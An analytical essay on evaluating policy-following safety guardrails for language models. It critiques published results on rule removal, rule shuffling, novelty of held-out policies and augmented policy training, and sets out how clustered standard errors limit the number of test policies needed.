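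Asking the model only about harm is too narrow a test of what it can do without the policy. In their audit of compliance detectors, Sadhu and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter model whether a request was harmful or unsafe. The model reached an AUC of 0.864 on a set of jailbreak prompts but only 0.179 on documents about compliance with AI regulation, far worse than guessing. A company can break a documentation rule without doing anything that sounds harmful. It is worth trying several wordings and reporting the highest score, since the aim is to find out how well the model can do without the policy.

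Even with a good question, a model may distinguish violations from other cases but flag too few of them because its threshold is too high. Qwen3Guard, a safety guardrail, had an F1 of 0.158 on the regulatory cases at its normal threshold. After the researchers used ten labelled pairs to choose a new threshold, its F1 rose to 0.804. Where a model supplies probabilities, the evaluator should compare AUC as well as accuracy, or choose a new threshold by the same method with and without the policy.

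Length can distort the comparison in the other direction. On DynaBench's 543 test conversations, the LPG-4B guardrail had an AUC of 0.681 with the correct policy, 0.687 with a policy from another case and 0.913 with no policy. But LPG-4B had a window of 1,024 tokens in this test, and the policy took up space that the conversation needed. The difference between two prompts' scores means little unless both prompts fit in the window.

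### Substituting the nearest training policy

A guardrail that has always had a policy in its prompt might also perform worse without one just because the prompt format is unfamiliar. Replacing the held-out policy with the nearest training policy avoids this because the format stays the same. If the developer hasn't published its training policies, evaluators can use the closest public policy instead.

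Suppose a guardrail scores 85% on a bank's held-out policy. With the fairer policy-free prompt it scores 78%, and with the nearest training policy it scores 80%. All three scores use the labels that are correct under the bank's policy. The guardrail can therefore reach 80% without seeing the bank's text, which leaves 20 points for the text to supply. It supplies 5 of them:

share supplied by the text = (s − b) / (1 − b) = (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 25%

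Here, s is the score with the held-out policy and b is the higher of the two baselines. With only the policy-free baseline, the policy text would appear to supply 7 of the 22 available points, or 32%. By the same calculation, the rule supplied 3.4 of the 12.5 points available to Llama-3.3-70B in *Verdict Without the Rule*, or 27%.

The formula takes the higher baseline because a substitute policy can mislead a model that follows it. A guardrail that applied the training policy perfectly would score 1 − d, which could be well below its score with no policy. All four general-purpose models in the table above did worse with a rule from another domain than with no rule.

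The 2 points between 78% and 80% could come from rules that the bank's policy shares with the training policy, or from the familiar format. Testing an unrelated policy of similar length would help distinguish these explanations. The 5-point gain from the bank's text is a net figure. In 1,000 items, the text might have corrected 90 verdicts and made 40 correct ones wrong, and the evaluator should report both numbers. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect guardrail would score about 97%, so the text supplied 5 of the 17 points available above 80%, or 29%.

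Testing a model only on the items it gets wrong without the policy can exaggerate how closely it follows the policy, even though those items seem to be the ones that need it. Sadhu and colleagues selected items this way, which left 94 to 187 cases for each general-purpose model. Swapping in another domain's rule changed 73% to 78% of verdicts on these cases, compared with 8% to 12% overall. They take this as a sign that models follow the rule closely when it matters. But they had selected cases in which the verdict changed when the rule was removed, and a swap also removes the rule. After allowing for how often each model gave each answer, the rate was clearly above chance for only one of the four models. Choosing the items with one model and testing another would avoid this problem, although only six cases met the condition for all four models.

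A stronger design builds the test from the start so that the model needs the policy to answer reliably. For their audit, Sadhu and colleagues built 200 sets, each with two rules and two cases. In one set, the first rule lets a bank run simplified checks on dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. The second rule swaps the limits. The two cases involve a retail account and an institutional account, each holding $2,500. Each case is a violation under one rule and compliant under the other, so a model that isn't given the rule can't score above 50%.

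Random guessing would get all four combinations right in 6.25% of sets. LPG-4B, which received each rule as a custom policy, did so in 1.0%. A guardrail that gives a case the same verdict under either rule can never get all four right, so it would score below chance. Llama-3.1-8B got no sets right when it had to answer in a single token, but it got about 74% of a sample of 40 right when it could reason first, so the task is solvable. The task also involves picking the right limit and comparing two numbers, so a guardrail might read the rule and still fail.

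Real policies change in similar ways. *Jev-Guard* (2026), a paper on checking the actions of AI agents, describes a request to keep analytics data for 90 days. When the researchers cut the policy's limit from 90 days to 30, the system still labelled the request "compliant". A single case can't establish a failure rate, but this one is a good model for a test item because the request clearly exceeds the new limit.

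### Removing only the violated rule

In the removal test described earlier, the correct verdict becomes "safe", but the prompt still contains a list and a sensible question. The *LPG* results are easier to interpret alongside each model's F1 with the full policy.

| Model | F1 with the full policy | Verdicts that turned to safe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | 55.1% | 82% |
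| DynaGuard-8B | 56.6% | 36% |

The natural reading of the result is that DynaGuard-8B still flagged 64% of the conversations after the rule they broke was removed. With no rules at all, it flagged almost nothing. Perhaps any list of rules prompts the guardrail to look for violations, and its verdict then depends on the conversation. An evaluator who ran only the omission test, which removes every rule, would have concluded that DynaGuard depended almost entirely on its policy.

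*LPG* goes further and says that training on policies eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about them. This comparison doesn't show that, because Qwen3-4B is a smaller model. Running the test on DynaGuard-8B's base model would be much more informative. The researchers also had a reason to look for faults in existing guardrails, since these tests motivate the design of their own guardrail.

The effect of removing a rule should be measured only on the conversations the guardrail flagged while the rule was present, because a guardrail that rarely flags anything will also answer "safe" after the removal. Suppose it flags 10 of 100 violating conversations with the rule in place, and still flags 5 of those 10 once the rule is gone. It now answers "safe" on 95% of all the conversations, but 90 of those 95 verdicts were "safe" before the removal. The removal changed the verdict on 50% of the conversations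 it had flagged.

*LPG* gives its rate for "the unsafe subset" without saying whether that means every violating conversation or only those that each model flagged at first. It probably means only those flagged at first. The F1 scores match those for a modified version of DynaBench, on which Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 63.05%. Together, its F1 score and accuracy imply that Qwen3-4B correctly flagged about 7% of all the items, or between 14% and 20% of the violations. If the 64% counted every violating conversation, Qwen3-4B would have flagged 36% of them after the removal, about twice as many as before, which seems unlikely.

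If so, and if the removal test used the same data, the 64% is based on fewer than 40 conversations and DynaGuard's 36% on about 100. The margins of error would be roughly 15 and 9 points, respectively. The gap between the two models is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Flip rates for substitution need a similar check. Suppose a model answers "compliant" with probability p before a change to the rule and q afterwards. If the two answers were unrelated, the share of verdicts that changed would be

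p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

For the four general-purpose models in *Verdict Without the Rule*, the expected rate is about 50%. Llama Guard answered "compliant" 98.5% of the time before and 99.6% after, so its expected rate is 1.9%. Its observed rate of 1.3% is therefore weak evidence of how it treats rules.

Deleting one rule doesn't always make a conversation acceptable. Cases in *SafePyramid* break about six rules on average, so removing one will usually leave several others in force. *LPG* removed every rule that the labels listed as violated. This is the right approach, but the labels may be incomplete. DynaBench's policies have 13.8 rules on average and as many as 91. If the evaluator deletes "Do not give discounts", a rule against departing from the published price list may still forbid the same reply.

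If the remaining rules cover a share c of the items, a perfect guardrail would change only 1 − c of its verdicts. For example, if c is 20%, DynaGuard's 36% means it changed at most 45% of the verdicts that should have changed. Two people can estimate c by relabelling a sample under the shortened list.

Sadhu and colleagues ran a removal test on LPG-4B, using 200 violating cases from their crossed sets with four unrelated rules added to each. LPG-4B flagged 182 of the cases. Removing the violated rule changed 44.5% of those 182 verdicts to safe, and deleting the whole list of rules had the same effect.

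The researchers then replaced the violated rule with its counterpart, which permits the case. Only 7.1% of the verdicts changed to safe. LPG-4B does read the list, since it cited the position of the relevant rule 91% to 95% of the time. It seems to have treated any rule on the right subject as a reason to flag the case, whatever the rule permitted. A removal test alone would not have shown this, so both tests are worth running.

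### Shuffling the rules

For its last test, *LPG* used GuardSet-X, a collection of conversations that are each judged by one rule. It placed that rule in a longer list and changed the order of the rules.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Mean accuracy, changed order | Items with a consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.60% | 72.83% | 79.64% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | 77.25% | 77.68% | 89.13% |
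| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.70% | 67.07% | 65.66% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65% | 74.23% | 86.73% |

DynaGuard's accuracy fell the most, by 7.4 points. Variation between runs is unlikely to explain the drop, because the accuracy of the smaller DynaGuard-4B had a standard deviation of only about 1 point across 15 separate repeated runs. GuardReasoner-3B, a guardrail that writes out its reasoning, became more accurate in the new orders even though its verdicts were inconsistent on about a third of the items.

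The researchers also cite the large standard deviations of the consistency scores, between 31 and 48 points, as a sign that verdicts change arbitrarily. But each item scores either 1 or 0 for consistency, so the standard deviation is always √(p(1 − p)), where p is the mean, and gives no information beyond the percentages in the table.

The removal and shuffling tests seem to reveal different failures, although *LPG* says they reveal the same one. DynaGuard's drop under shuffling is evidence that the list does affect it, though in the wrong way. Stable verdicts also don't show that a guardrail follows the rules. LPG-4B kept the same verdict in 92.5% of cases after a reordering, but it hardly reacted when a rule's meaning was reversed.

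The evaluator should avoid shuffling the rules of a policy that ranks them by position or contains an exception such as "Despite the rule above", which makes no sense in a new place.

### Why using a policy doesn't make it new

These tests measure whether a model's verdicts depend on the policy text it is given, which is separate from how novel the policy is relative to earlier training. A model can ignore a novel policy or use a familiar one.

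A guardrail can use the policy text it is given even when it already knows the policy. For example, a guardrail could apply the weapon rule almost perfectly from memory. If deleting that rule changes 95% of its "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", and no other rule covers the items, the guardrail is clearly using the text. This is useful to an operator who wants to switch rules on and off, but it is no evidence that the guardrail could apply a rule it had never encountered.

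A model can label posts correctly under a new policy without using the policy. Suppose a games forum bans the sale of high-ranking accounts, and the reference set contains no similar rule. A model that isn't shown the policy might still flag most of the offending posts, because strangers offering logins for cash look like a scam. A high score on this policy would therefore be weak evidence of generalization, even though the policy is new.

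Even a large gain in score from adding the policy text doesn't prove that the rule is new to the model. For example, a model may have learned in training that some websites ban alcohol advertising and others allow it. Without a policy, it would have to guess which kind of site it is judging, and would score about 50%. Adding one sentence of policy could raise that to 95%. The text would then account for 90% of the possible improvement, but it would only have identified which of two familiar rules to apply. Only a comparison with the training policies, or with public policies if the training ones are hidden, could show that the model had probably seen both rules in training.

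## How familiar policies inflate claims of generalization

Suppose an evaluator holds out ten policies. Seven of them restate training policies in other words, and a guardrail scores 90% on each. The other three are new, and it scores 60% on each. The average is

(7 × 90% + 3 × 60%) / 10 = 81%

The developer can truthfully report 81% on ten unseen policies, even though the guardrail came nowhere near that score on any new one.

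If a share w of the policies is familiar, and the guardrail scores s_f on the familiar policies and s_n on the new ones, the average exceeds the score on new policies by

w × (s_f − s_n)

If a guardrail is 90% accurate on seven held-out policies that restate training policies and 60% accurate on three new ones, its average is 81%, which is 21 points above its accuracy on the new policies. The developer can raise the average to 85.5% without improving the guardrail by adding ten more restated policies at 90%. Pooling the test items can also raise it. If each familiar policy has 200 items and each new one has 50, the pooled accuracy on the original ten policies is 87%.

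### Scores by novelty band

Reporting a separate score for each novelty band avoids the problem. The table adds a second guardrail and the base model, again with invented numbers.

| Band | Policies | Base model | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates a training policy | 7 | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| New | 3 | 45% | 60% | 72% |
| Average of all ten | 10 | 75.1% | 81% | 80.4% |

Guardrail A has the higher average, but guardrail B is the better choice for an operator whose policy resembles nothing in the training data. A's 90% score also reflects less improvement from training than its 60% score, since the first is only 2 points above the base model's score and the second is 15 points above.

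The evaluator can sort the policies with the category crosswalk or by decision distance, and should do so before running the guardrail. Otherwise the evaluator may label a policy "new" because the guardrail failed on it. A third band, for familiar subjects with a changed boundary, is often worth adding because those policies don't fit well in either of the other two.

*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a moderation model fine-tuned to generalize across "previously unseen safety taxonomies", and cites strong results on benchmarks from outside the model's training domain. But the training data includes open-source safety datasets, and public safety taxonomies overlap a lot. The strength of the claim therefore depends on how many of the unseen taxonomies restate categories from those datasets.

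### Seen, mixed and unseen policies

*Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) examined several widely used guardrails using an explicit definition of novelty. The MLCommons taxonomy counts as the seen policy. A policy is unseen if its risk categories are absent from MLCommons, or if it interprets its categories in a way specific to one domain. A mixed policy has some categories that overlap with MLCommons and some new ones.

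| Benchmark | Label | Test prompts | Examples of categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | Seen | 1,960 | Violence, hate, profanity |
| AILuminate | Seen | 1,204, all unsafe | Violent crimes, defamation, elections |
| Do-Not-Answer | Mixed | 939, all unsafe | Illegal activity, misleading information |
| FinancialRisk | Unseen | 2,333 | Financial services impartiality, confidential disclosure, defamation |

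The definition is clearer than most, but it gives each benchmark a single label. FinancialRisk, an updated version of the dataset by Gehrmann and colleagues, includes defamation and personal information, and MLCommons has categories for both. Categories with the same name may follow different rules, as *PolyGuard* points out, but a single score for FinancialRisk probably still averages over several degrees of novelty. Researchers also disagree about the labels. The GSPR study counted Do-Not-Answer's taxonomy as unseen, while Liu's team calls it mixed.

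Another difficulty is that the guardrails had different training policies. Llama Guard 3 trained on the MLCommons hazards, but ShieldGemma covers only four types of harm: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech. Elections count as "seen" for ShieldGemma only because MLCommons lists them.

For each guardrail, Liu and colleagues also tested a general-purpose model from the same family. All the models received the relevant policy in the prompt and judged whether a user's request was safe. Recall is the share of violations that a model flags.

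| Model | Aegis F1 | FinancialRisk F1 | Aegis recall | FinancialRisk recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
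| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Granite-Guardian-8B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Granite-8B-Instruct | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

All five guardrails have a lower F1 on FinancialRisk than on Aegis, and four score below their general-purpose counterparts on it. These results come from the paper's tables, which its text doesn't always match. The introduction mentions a drop of more than 24 points, but the largest in the table is 19. One passage also gives Llama-Guard-3-8B's scores as 0.76 and 0.62. On the harder task of naming the violated category, the text reports a fall from 0.47 to 0.38 for the same guardrail, but the corresponding table shows a rise from 0.51 to 0.53.

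The F1 drops are hard to interpret because F1 depends on how common violations are. A model that flags every prompt catches every violation, and its precision equals the share of prompts that are violations. Its F1 would be 0.73 if that share were 57%, and 0.55 if it were 38%. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had an F1 of 0.72 on Aegis and 0.54 on FinancialRisk, with precision of 0.57 and 0.38, so it was probably flagging nearly everything on both datasets. Its F1 fell by 18 points even though its behaviour hardly changed.

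Recall doesn't have this problem, and it supports the study's conclusion better. From Aegis to FinancialRisk, the guardrails lost 9 to 34 points of recall, and in every pair the general-purpose model lost less. The difference within a pair ranges from 4 points for Llama-Guard-3-8B to 14 for ShieldGemma-2B and Granite-Guardian-8B. Guardrail training seems to make these models worse at catching violations of financial policies than of standard ones, though the effect is small for Llama-Guard-3-8B.

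The Llama pairs are also less well matched than the others. According to the paper's appendix, ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian started from instruction-tuned models, while Llama Guard 3 started from a Llama "base". If "base" means the model before instruction tuning, some of the gap between Llama Guard and Llama-Instruct comes from instruction tuning that Llama Guard never had.

### Training on altered policies

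Liu and colleagues suspected that the guardrails had memorized links between their training policies and the verdicts. Their remedy, Augmented Policy Training (APT), takes 24,096 labelled prompts from Aegis and adds a second copy of each with a changed policy.

For 16,344 of the copies, the researchers deleted between one and five categories at random and renumbered the rest. They always left at least one category that an unsafe prompt violated, so its verdict stayed the same, but the number of the correct category could change. For instance, the correct category for a question about injecting drugs changed from number 5 to number 3.

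For the other 7,752 copies, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the policy so that a safe prompt became unsafe, either by tightening an existing category or by adding a new one. For example, "Do you think it would be fine for humans to eat any animal?" is safe under the Aegis policy but violates a version with an added category on the ethical treatment of animals.

The researchers then fine-tuned two small models on the originals and copies together and compared them with models fine-tuned on the originals alone. In this table, category F1 measures whether a model names the right category.

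| Model | Aegis F1 | Do-Not-Answer recall | FinancialRisk F1 | FinancialRisk category F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| With ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| With APT | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| With ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| With APT | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.34 |

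APT beats ordinary fine-tuning on FinancialRisk for both models. But relative to their scores before any guardrail training, Llama gains 29 points of F1 while Gemma loses 1. The retained gain, which is the improvement on held-out policies divided by the improvement on seen ones, is about 1.9 for Llama and −0.2 for Gemma.

Llama's 1.9 looks large because the untrained model flagged nearly every prompt. APT raised Llama's precision on FinancialRisk from 0.38 to 0.90, and much of the gain came from learning not to flag everything. Gemma could already judge the financial prompts fairly well. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its score by 6 points and APT avoided 5 of them, so for Gemma the method mostly limited the damage from training. On Do-Not-Answer, Gemma with APT caught fewer violations than either other version.

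The category scores are more encouraging, because both models got better at using an unfamiliar list. The scores are still well below Llama-Guard-3-8B's 0.53 and ShieldGemma-9B's 0.62. The paper's claim that a 1B model can match 8B guardrails on unseen policies therefore holds for the safe-or-unsafe verdict but not for naming the category.

Ordinary fine-tuning also hurt category naming on a benchmark that counts as seen. The fine-tuned Llama had a category F1 of 0.80 on Aegis but 0.16 on AILuminate, and the fine-tuned Gemma fell from 0.80 to 0.13. Both benchmarks cover violence, sexual content, hate and privacy. If moving between two familiar lists of categories can lower scores this much, new subject matter is probably not the only reason for the scores of 0.02 and 0.01 on FinancialRisk.

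The paper's ablation, which removes or replaces parts of the method, is good evidence that the altered policies explain Llama's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. On FinancialRisk, duplicating the original prompts to match APT's quantity of data gave an F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for deleting categories and 0.83 for combining deletion with rewriting. Rewriting alone made the model flag far too much, with a recall of 1.00 and precision of 0.50, which makes sense because every rewritten policy turns a safe prompt into a violation. APT never trains a model on the reverse case, where a new exemption makes an unsafe prompt acceptable. Liu and colleagues say that such edits would be harder to automate reliably.

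FinancialRisk is also slightly less novel to the APT models than to the older guardrails. The instructions to Claude listed financial services as one possible area for new categories. The most common new categories were manipulation (about 30%), deception (about 10%), and unauthorized role-playing or impersonation (about 10%), and some of these may resemble the held-out categories. The researchers also used 800 other FinancialRisk prompts for validation while developing the models. The test prompts stayed out of training, but the reference set for APT should still include Claude's new categories. A report should also disclose that the researchers used the held-out domain to help guide development.

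Two additional benchmarks contain only unsafe prompts, so a model that flags everything would have a recall of 1.00 on both. APT raised Llama's recall on medical ethics to 0.99, but it was already 0.95 without any guardrail training. On a benchmark of risks drawn from regulations and company policies, APT lowered recall from 0.90 to 0.77.

### Do errors rise with distance from training?

Liu and colleagues also argue that guardrails perform worst on the policies that differ most from those in training. They point to high miss rates (the share of violations a model labels safe) in six categories they consider far from MLCommons, and low ones in three they consider close. They give no numerical distance for any category.

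Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a useful check because it has had no guardrail training on MLCommons. If distance from that training causes the errors, Llama-Guard-3-8B should miss more than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct mainly in the categories far from MLCommons. The table includes the nine categories named in the paper, plus four that MLCommons plainly covers under the same or a similar name.

| Category | Relation to MLCommons | Missed by Llama-Guard-3-8B | Missed by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Difference |
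|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading information | Far | 92% | 61% | 31 |
| Leaks of sensitive information | Far | 87% | 46% | 41 |
| Treating the chatbot as human | Far | 78% | 46% | 32 |
| Counterfactual narrative | Far | 74% | 29% | 45 |
| Financial services impartiality | Far | 63% | 39% | 24 |
| Confidential disclosure | Far | 61% | 30% | 31 |
| Hate speech | Close | 74% | 9% | 65 |
| Adult content | Close | 71% | 0% | 71 |
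| Personal privacy | Close | 62% | 41% | 21 |
| Defamation | Close | 47% | 0% | 47 |
| Personally identifiable information | Close | 23% | 13% | 10 |
| Social media headline risk | Close | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| Illegal activity | Close | 8% | 0% | 8 |

Llama Guard misses an average of 76% of violations in the far categories and 44% in the close ones, which fits the claim. But the general-purpose model, which never had Llama Guard's training, misses 42% in the far categories and 9% in the close ones. The gap between far and close is therefore similar for both models, at about 32 points for Llama Guard and 33 for the general-purpose model. Llama Guard's miss rate is an average of 34 points higher in both groups.

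Hate speech and adult content fit the claim least well. MLCommons covers both, yet Llama Guard's rate of extra misses is much higher there than in any far category. The difference is also large, at 73 points, for inappropriate language in FinancialRisk. That category is harder to classify as near or far because Aegis covers profanity but MLCommons doesn't.

Part of the claim still holds. The general-purpose model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already misses 61% of the misleading-information prompts, so Llama Guard can do at most 39 points worse on them. In relative terms, Llama Guard catches about 58% fewer prompts than the general-purpose model in the far categories and about 38% fewer in the close ones. Distance therefore does seem to matter, but the relative drop within the close categories ranges from 8% for illegal activity to 71% for hate speech and adult content, so something else must matter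 a great deal too.

Llama Guard's lower recall may come from a general tendency to under-flag. It trails the general-purpose model by 24 points on Aegis and 19 on AILuminate, where the policies are supposed to be familiar, by 37 on Do-Not-Answer, the mixed benchmark, and by 28 on FinancialRisk, the unseen one. If distance from the training policies were the main cause, the gap should be largest on FinancialRisk.

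A difference in boundaries could explain the close categories. Do-Not-Answer might count milder requests as adult content than MLCommons does, and Llama Guard might be applying the narrower rule it learned. Then the category would be close in subject but far in decision distance, and Liu and colleagues would be right about overfitting but wrong about where to look for it. Labelling a sample of the prompts under both definitions would settle the question.

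The comparison also can't show why both models do worse on the far categories. Some prompts in those categories may look innocent. For example, a hypothetical user might ask a chatbot whether it ever gets lonely, which would fall under treating the chatbot as human. Or the general-purpose model's safety training may have covered hate and sex more thoroughly than misleading information. Subtracting the general-purpose model's miss rates removes any effect the two models share, including the effect of familiarity from earlier training.

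Comparing APT with ordinary fine-tuning avoids some of these problems because both start from the same Llama model. APT cut the miss rate from 92% to 45% for financial services impartiality and from 17% to 7% for personally identifiable information. The first drop is far larger in percentage points, as the paper emphasizes, but the proportional reductions are similar, at about 51% and 59%.

### When the benchmark overlaps with training

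Overlap can also make a good training method look useless, because a model that already applies the test policies well has little room to improve. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) fine-tuned two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WildGuardMix, a dataset of conventional harms. One version gave its verdict directly, and the other wrote out its reasoning first. They tested both on two sets of custom policies.

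The first, DynaGuardrail, is unrelated to the DynaGuard model despite the similar name. It covers general safety, prompt injection (instructions planted to hijack a model), and bans on financial and tax advice. The second is CoSApien, the set of five configs described earlier.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DynaGuardrail F1 | CoSApien F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail training | 0.746 | 0.822 |
| Fine-tuned, direct verdict | 0.871 | 0.818 |
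| Fine-tuned, with reasoning | 0.876 | 0.882 |

Reasoning added half a point on DynaGuardrail and more than 6 points on CoSApien. Sreedhar and colleagues attribute the modest gain on DynaGuardrail to overlap between taxonomies. They didn't measure the overlap, but the middle row supports their explanation. Training on ordinary harms raised the DynaGuardrail score by 12.5 points and left CoSApien almost unchanged, so models can apparently learn much of what DynaGuardrail tests from conventional safety data.

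Other possible explanations are that the models were already close to the highest score DynaGuardrail's labels allow, or that fine-tuning had taught them the task format. The half-point gain is itself doubtful because it is smaller than the 0.006 standard deviation across repeated runs of the reasoning model. Also, a simple average of the four policy scores for the direct version is 0.885, not 0.871, which would turn the gain into a small loss. In a repeat of the experiment with Gemma-3-4B, reasoning lowered the DynaGuardrail score from 0.844 to 0.830 and raised the CoSApien score from 0.818 to 0.837. The direction of these changes is consistent with overlap, but the CoSApien gain is much smaller than in the original experiment.

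The paper summarizes the results on both benchmarks as a 3–4% improvement on custom policies. For Llama, that average combines almost no change on one set of policies with a substantial gain on the other. Within CoSApien, the score for the games studio's policy rose from 0.720 to 0.865 with reasoning, while the score for a language policy stayed at about 0.97. The games policy departs from standard rules about violence, and one would expect reasoning to help with a policy like that.

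*UniGuard* comes closer to measuring how much familiarity with the policies improves results, because it compares the default guardrail with the variant also trained on PolicyGuardBench policies.

| Benchmark | Default F1 | With added policies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuardBench, same domain as the added policies | 64.78 | 70.26 | 5.48 |
| DynaBench, business rules | 74.93 | 75.32 | 0.39 |
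| ATBench, records of AI agents at work | 66.40 | 66.54 | 0.14 |

The researchers say the gain on PolicyGuardBench is expected, given the shared domain. The improvement averages 2 points across the three benchmarks, but 91% of it comes from PolicyGuardBench. A claim that policy training improves generalization by 2 points would therefore mislead readers about what to expect in a new domain.

Of the other two benchmarks, DynaBench is the more informative comparison because it also requires the guardrail to apply a supplied policy, whereas ATBench tests whether a guardrail can recognize unsafe behaviour in an unfamiliar kind of record. The near-zero gain on DynaBench suggests that the variant learned something specific to PolicyGuardBench and very little about following policies in general. It may have learned the content of the policies or the way PolicyGuardBench presents them. Adding the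 same amount of data with policies from another domain would help separate these two possibilities, just as Liu's duplicated prompts separated the effect of altered policies from that of extra data.

*UniGuard* classifies PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench as "policy-unseen" for its default version because that version's training data contains no explicit policies, but the data could still contain the same harms. *UniGuard* does list unseen content as a separate type, and it explicitly doesn't claim robustness to entirely new safety domains or policies.

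### When a familiar test is the right test

A developer could reply that most customers don't write strange policies. They want to block hate speech, threats and sexual content, using policies that perhaps differ from the usual ones by a few words, and a guardrail that has memorized the usual policies serves them well. These customers would learn very little from a benchmark of fictional rules about embers and stewards.

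This is a good argument for including familiar policies in a test, and sometimes for giving them most of the weight. If 95% of the policies in use restate familiar ones, the guardrail from the opening example would average 88.5% across all policies in use, and its 60% on new policies would be a poor forecast of its performance for most operators. Even the 81% would be accurate for a provider whose customers happened to have seven familiar policies for every three new ones.

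A familiar test can lead to the right decision, as with the dual-mode model in *Safety Through Reasoning*, which can either answer directly or reason first. The two modes scored 0.847 and 0.846 on standard safety benchmarks, so an operator with a standard policy gains nothing from reasoning. Full reasoning also increased the average time per item by about 171%. On CoSApien, the model scored 0.832 without reasoning and 0.865 with it, which might justify the delay for an operator with unusual rules. Sreedhar and colleagues recommend choosing the mode this way, which requires separate results for familiar and altered policies.

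The reply is weaker for a guardrail sold mainly on letting customers write their own rules, because the customers who need that feature are the most likely to have a policy for which the score on familiar policies is misleading. Hoover and colleagues had this kind of use in mind when they wrote test rules outside the scope of their training set. An operator may also not realize that its policy is unusual. For example, a standard ban on hate speech with an exemption for news reports looks familiar, and it will mostly produce the same verdicts as the ban without the exemption, unless the operator is a newspaper and the exemption applies often.

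Developers can therefore use any of these tests, provided that the claim matches the policies in it.

| Held-out policies in the test | Claim that a good result can support |
|---|---|
| Restatements of training policies | The guardrail applies familiar rules to new content and copes with new wording |
| Further policies from a training domain, as in the *UniGuard* variant | Training carries over to other policies in that domain |
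| Familiar subjects with changed boundaries, as in CoSApien | The guardrail can follow an operator's departures from standard rules |
| New subjects, with the base model tested on the same items | Guardrail training improves judgments on subjects it didn't cover |
| A representative sample of the policies that operators use | The guardrail will perform about this well for similar operators |

The last claim requires evidence about the policies operators write. A developer that hosts the guardrail may be able to sample its customers' policies, with their permission, and count how many fall into each band. An outside evaluator usually can't, but can publish the score for each band so that operators can apply their own weights.

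## How many held-out policies are needed and what to report

The reliability of a separate score for new policies is limited by how many new policies it covers. If a guardrail misapplies the bank's rule about its own products, it will probably misclassify most of the conversations that depend on that rule. Testing it on 1,000 of these conversations instead of 100 gives a more precise score for the bank's rule, but almost no information about how the guardrail would handle an airline's refund rule.

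Published tests tend to use many prompts but few policies. Zhang and colleagues tested CoSAlign on three unseen configs, *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* tested each single-policy model on four unseen policies, and PolicyShiftBench, the benchmark in *PolicyShiftGuard*, has 12 policies.

### The design effect

Items that share a policy form a cluster. The within-policy correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two results are when they come from the same policy. It is 0 if sharing a policy makes no difference, and 1 if a guardrail gets either all or none of a policy's items right. With m items per policy,

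design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

and the effective sample is the number of items divided by the design effect.

Take 12 policies, 1,000 items and a correlation of 0.1. Each policy has about 83 items, so the design effect is 1 + 82.3 × 0.1, or about 9.2, and the effective sample is about 108. If the guardrail is 70% accurate, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 108) = 4.4 points

The usual formula, which divides by 1,000, gives a standard error of 1.4 points, and so a 95% interval of about 3 points either side of the score. The correct interval is roughly 9 points either side.

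Adding items to the same 12 policies barely reduces the standard error. It is 4.3 points with 2,000 items and can't fall below 4.2, because the effective sample size can't exceed 12 / 0.1 = 120. Spreading the original 1,000 items over 24 policies would reduce the standard error to 3.3 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this correction into language model evaluation from the social sciences. His formula adds a term for every pair of items in the same cluster:

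SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where n is the number of items, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different items in one cluster, and s̄ is the average score. If every cluster has m items, there are n(m − 1) ordered pairs, and their average product is ρ times the variance of the scores. The right-hand side then equals SE² times the design effect. The full formula is better for a finished test because it handles policies of unequal size and nobody has to guess ρ.

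A correlation of 0.1 isn't especially pessimistic. When Miller applied the formula to real results on MGSM, which has 250 math problems translated into ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. That implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the standard error tripled.

The design effect also gives a rough estimate of how many policies a test needs. This table shows how many are needed for a 95% interval of ±5 points around a 70% score, using the normal approximation.

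| Items per policy | Policies needed if ρ = 0.1 | Policies needed if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91 | 142 |
| 20 | 47 | 109 |
| 80 | 36 | 100 |
| Unlimited | 33 | 97 |

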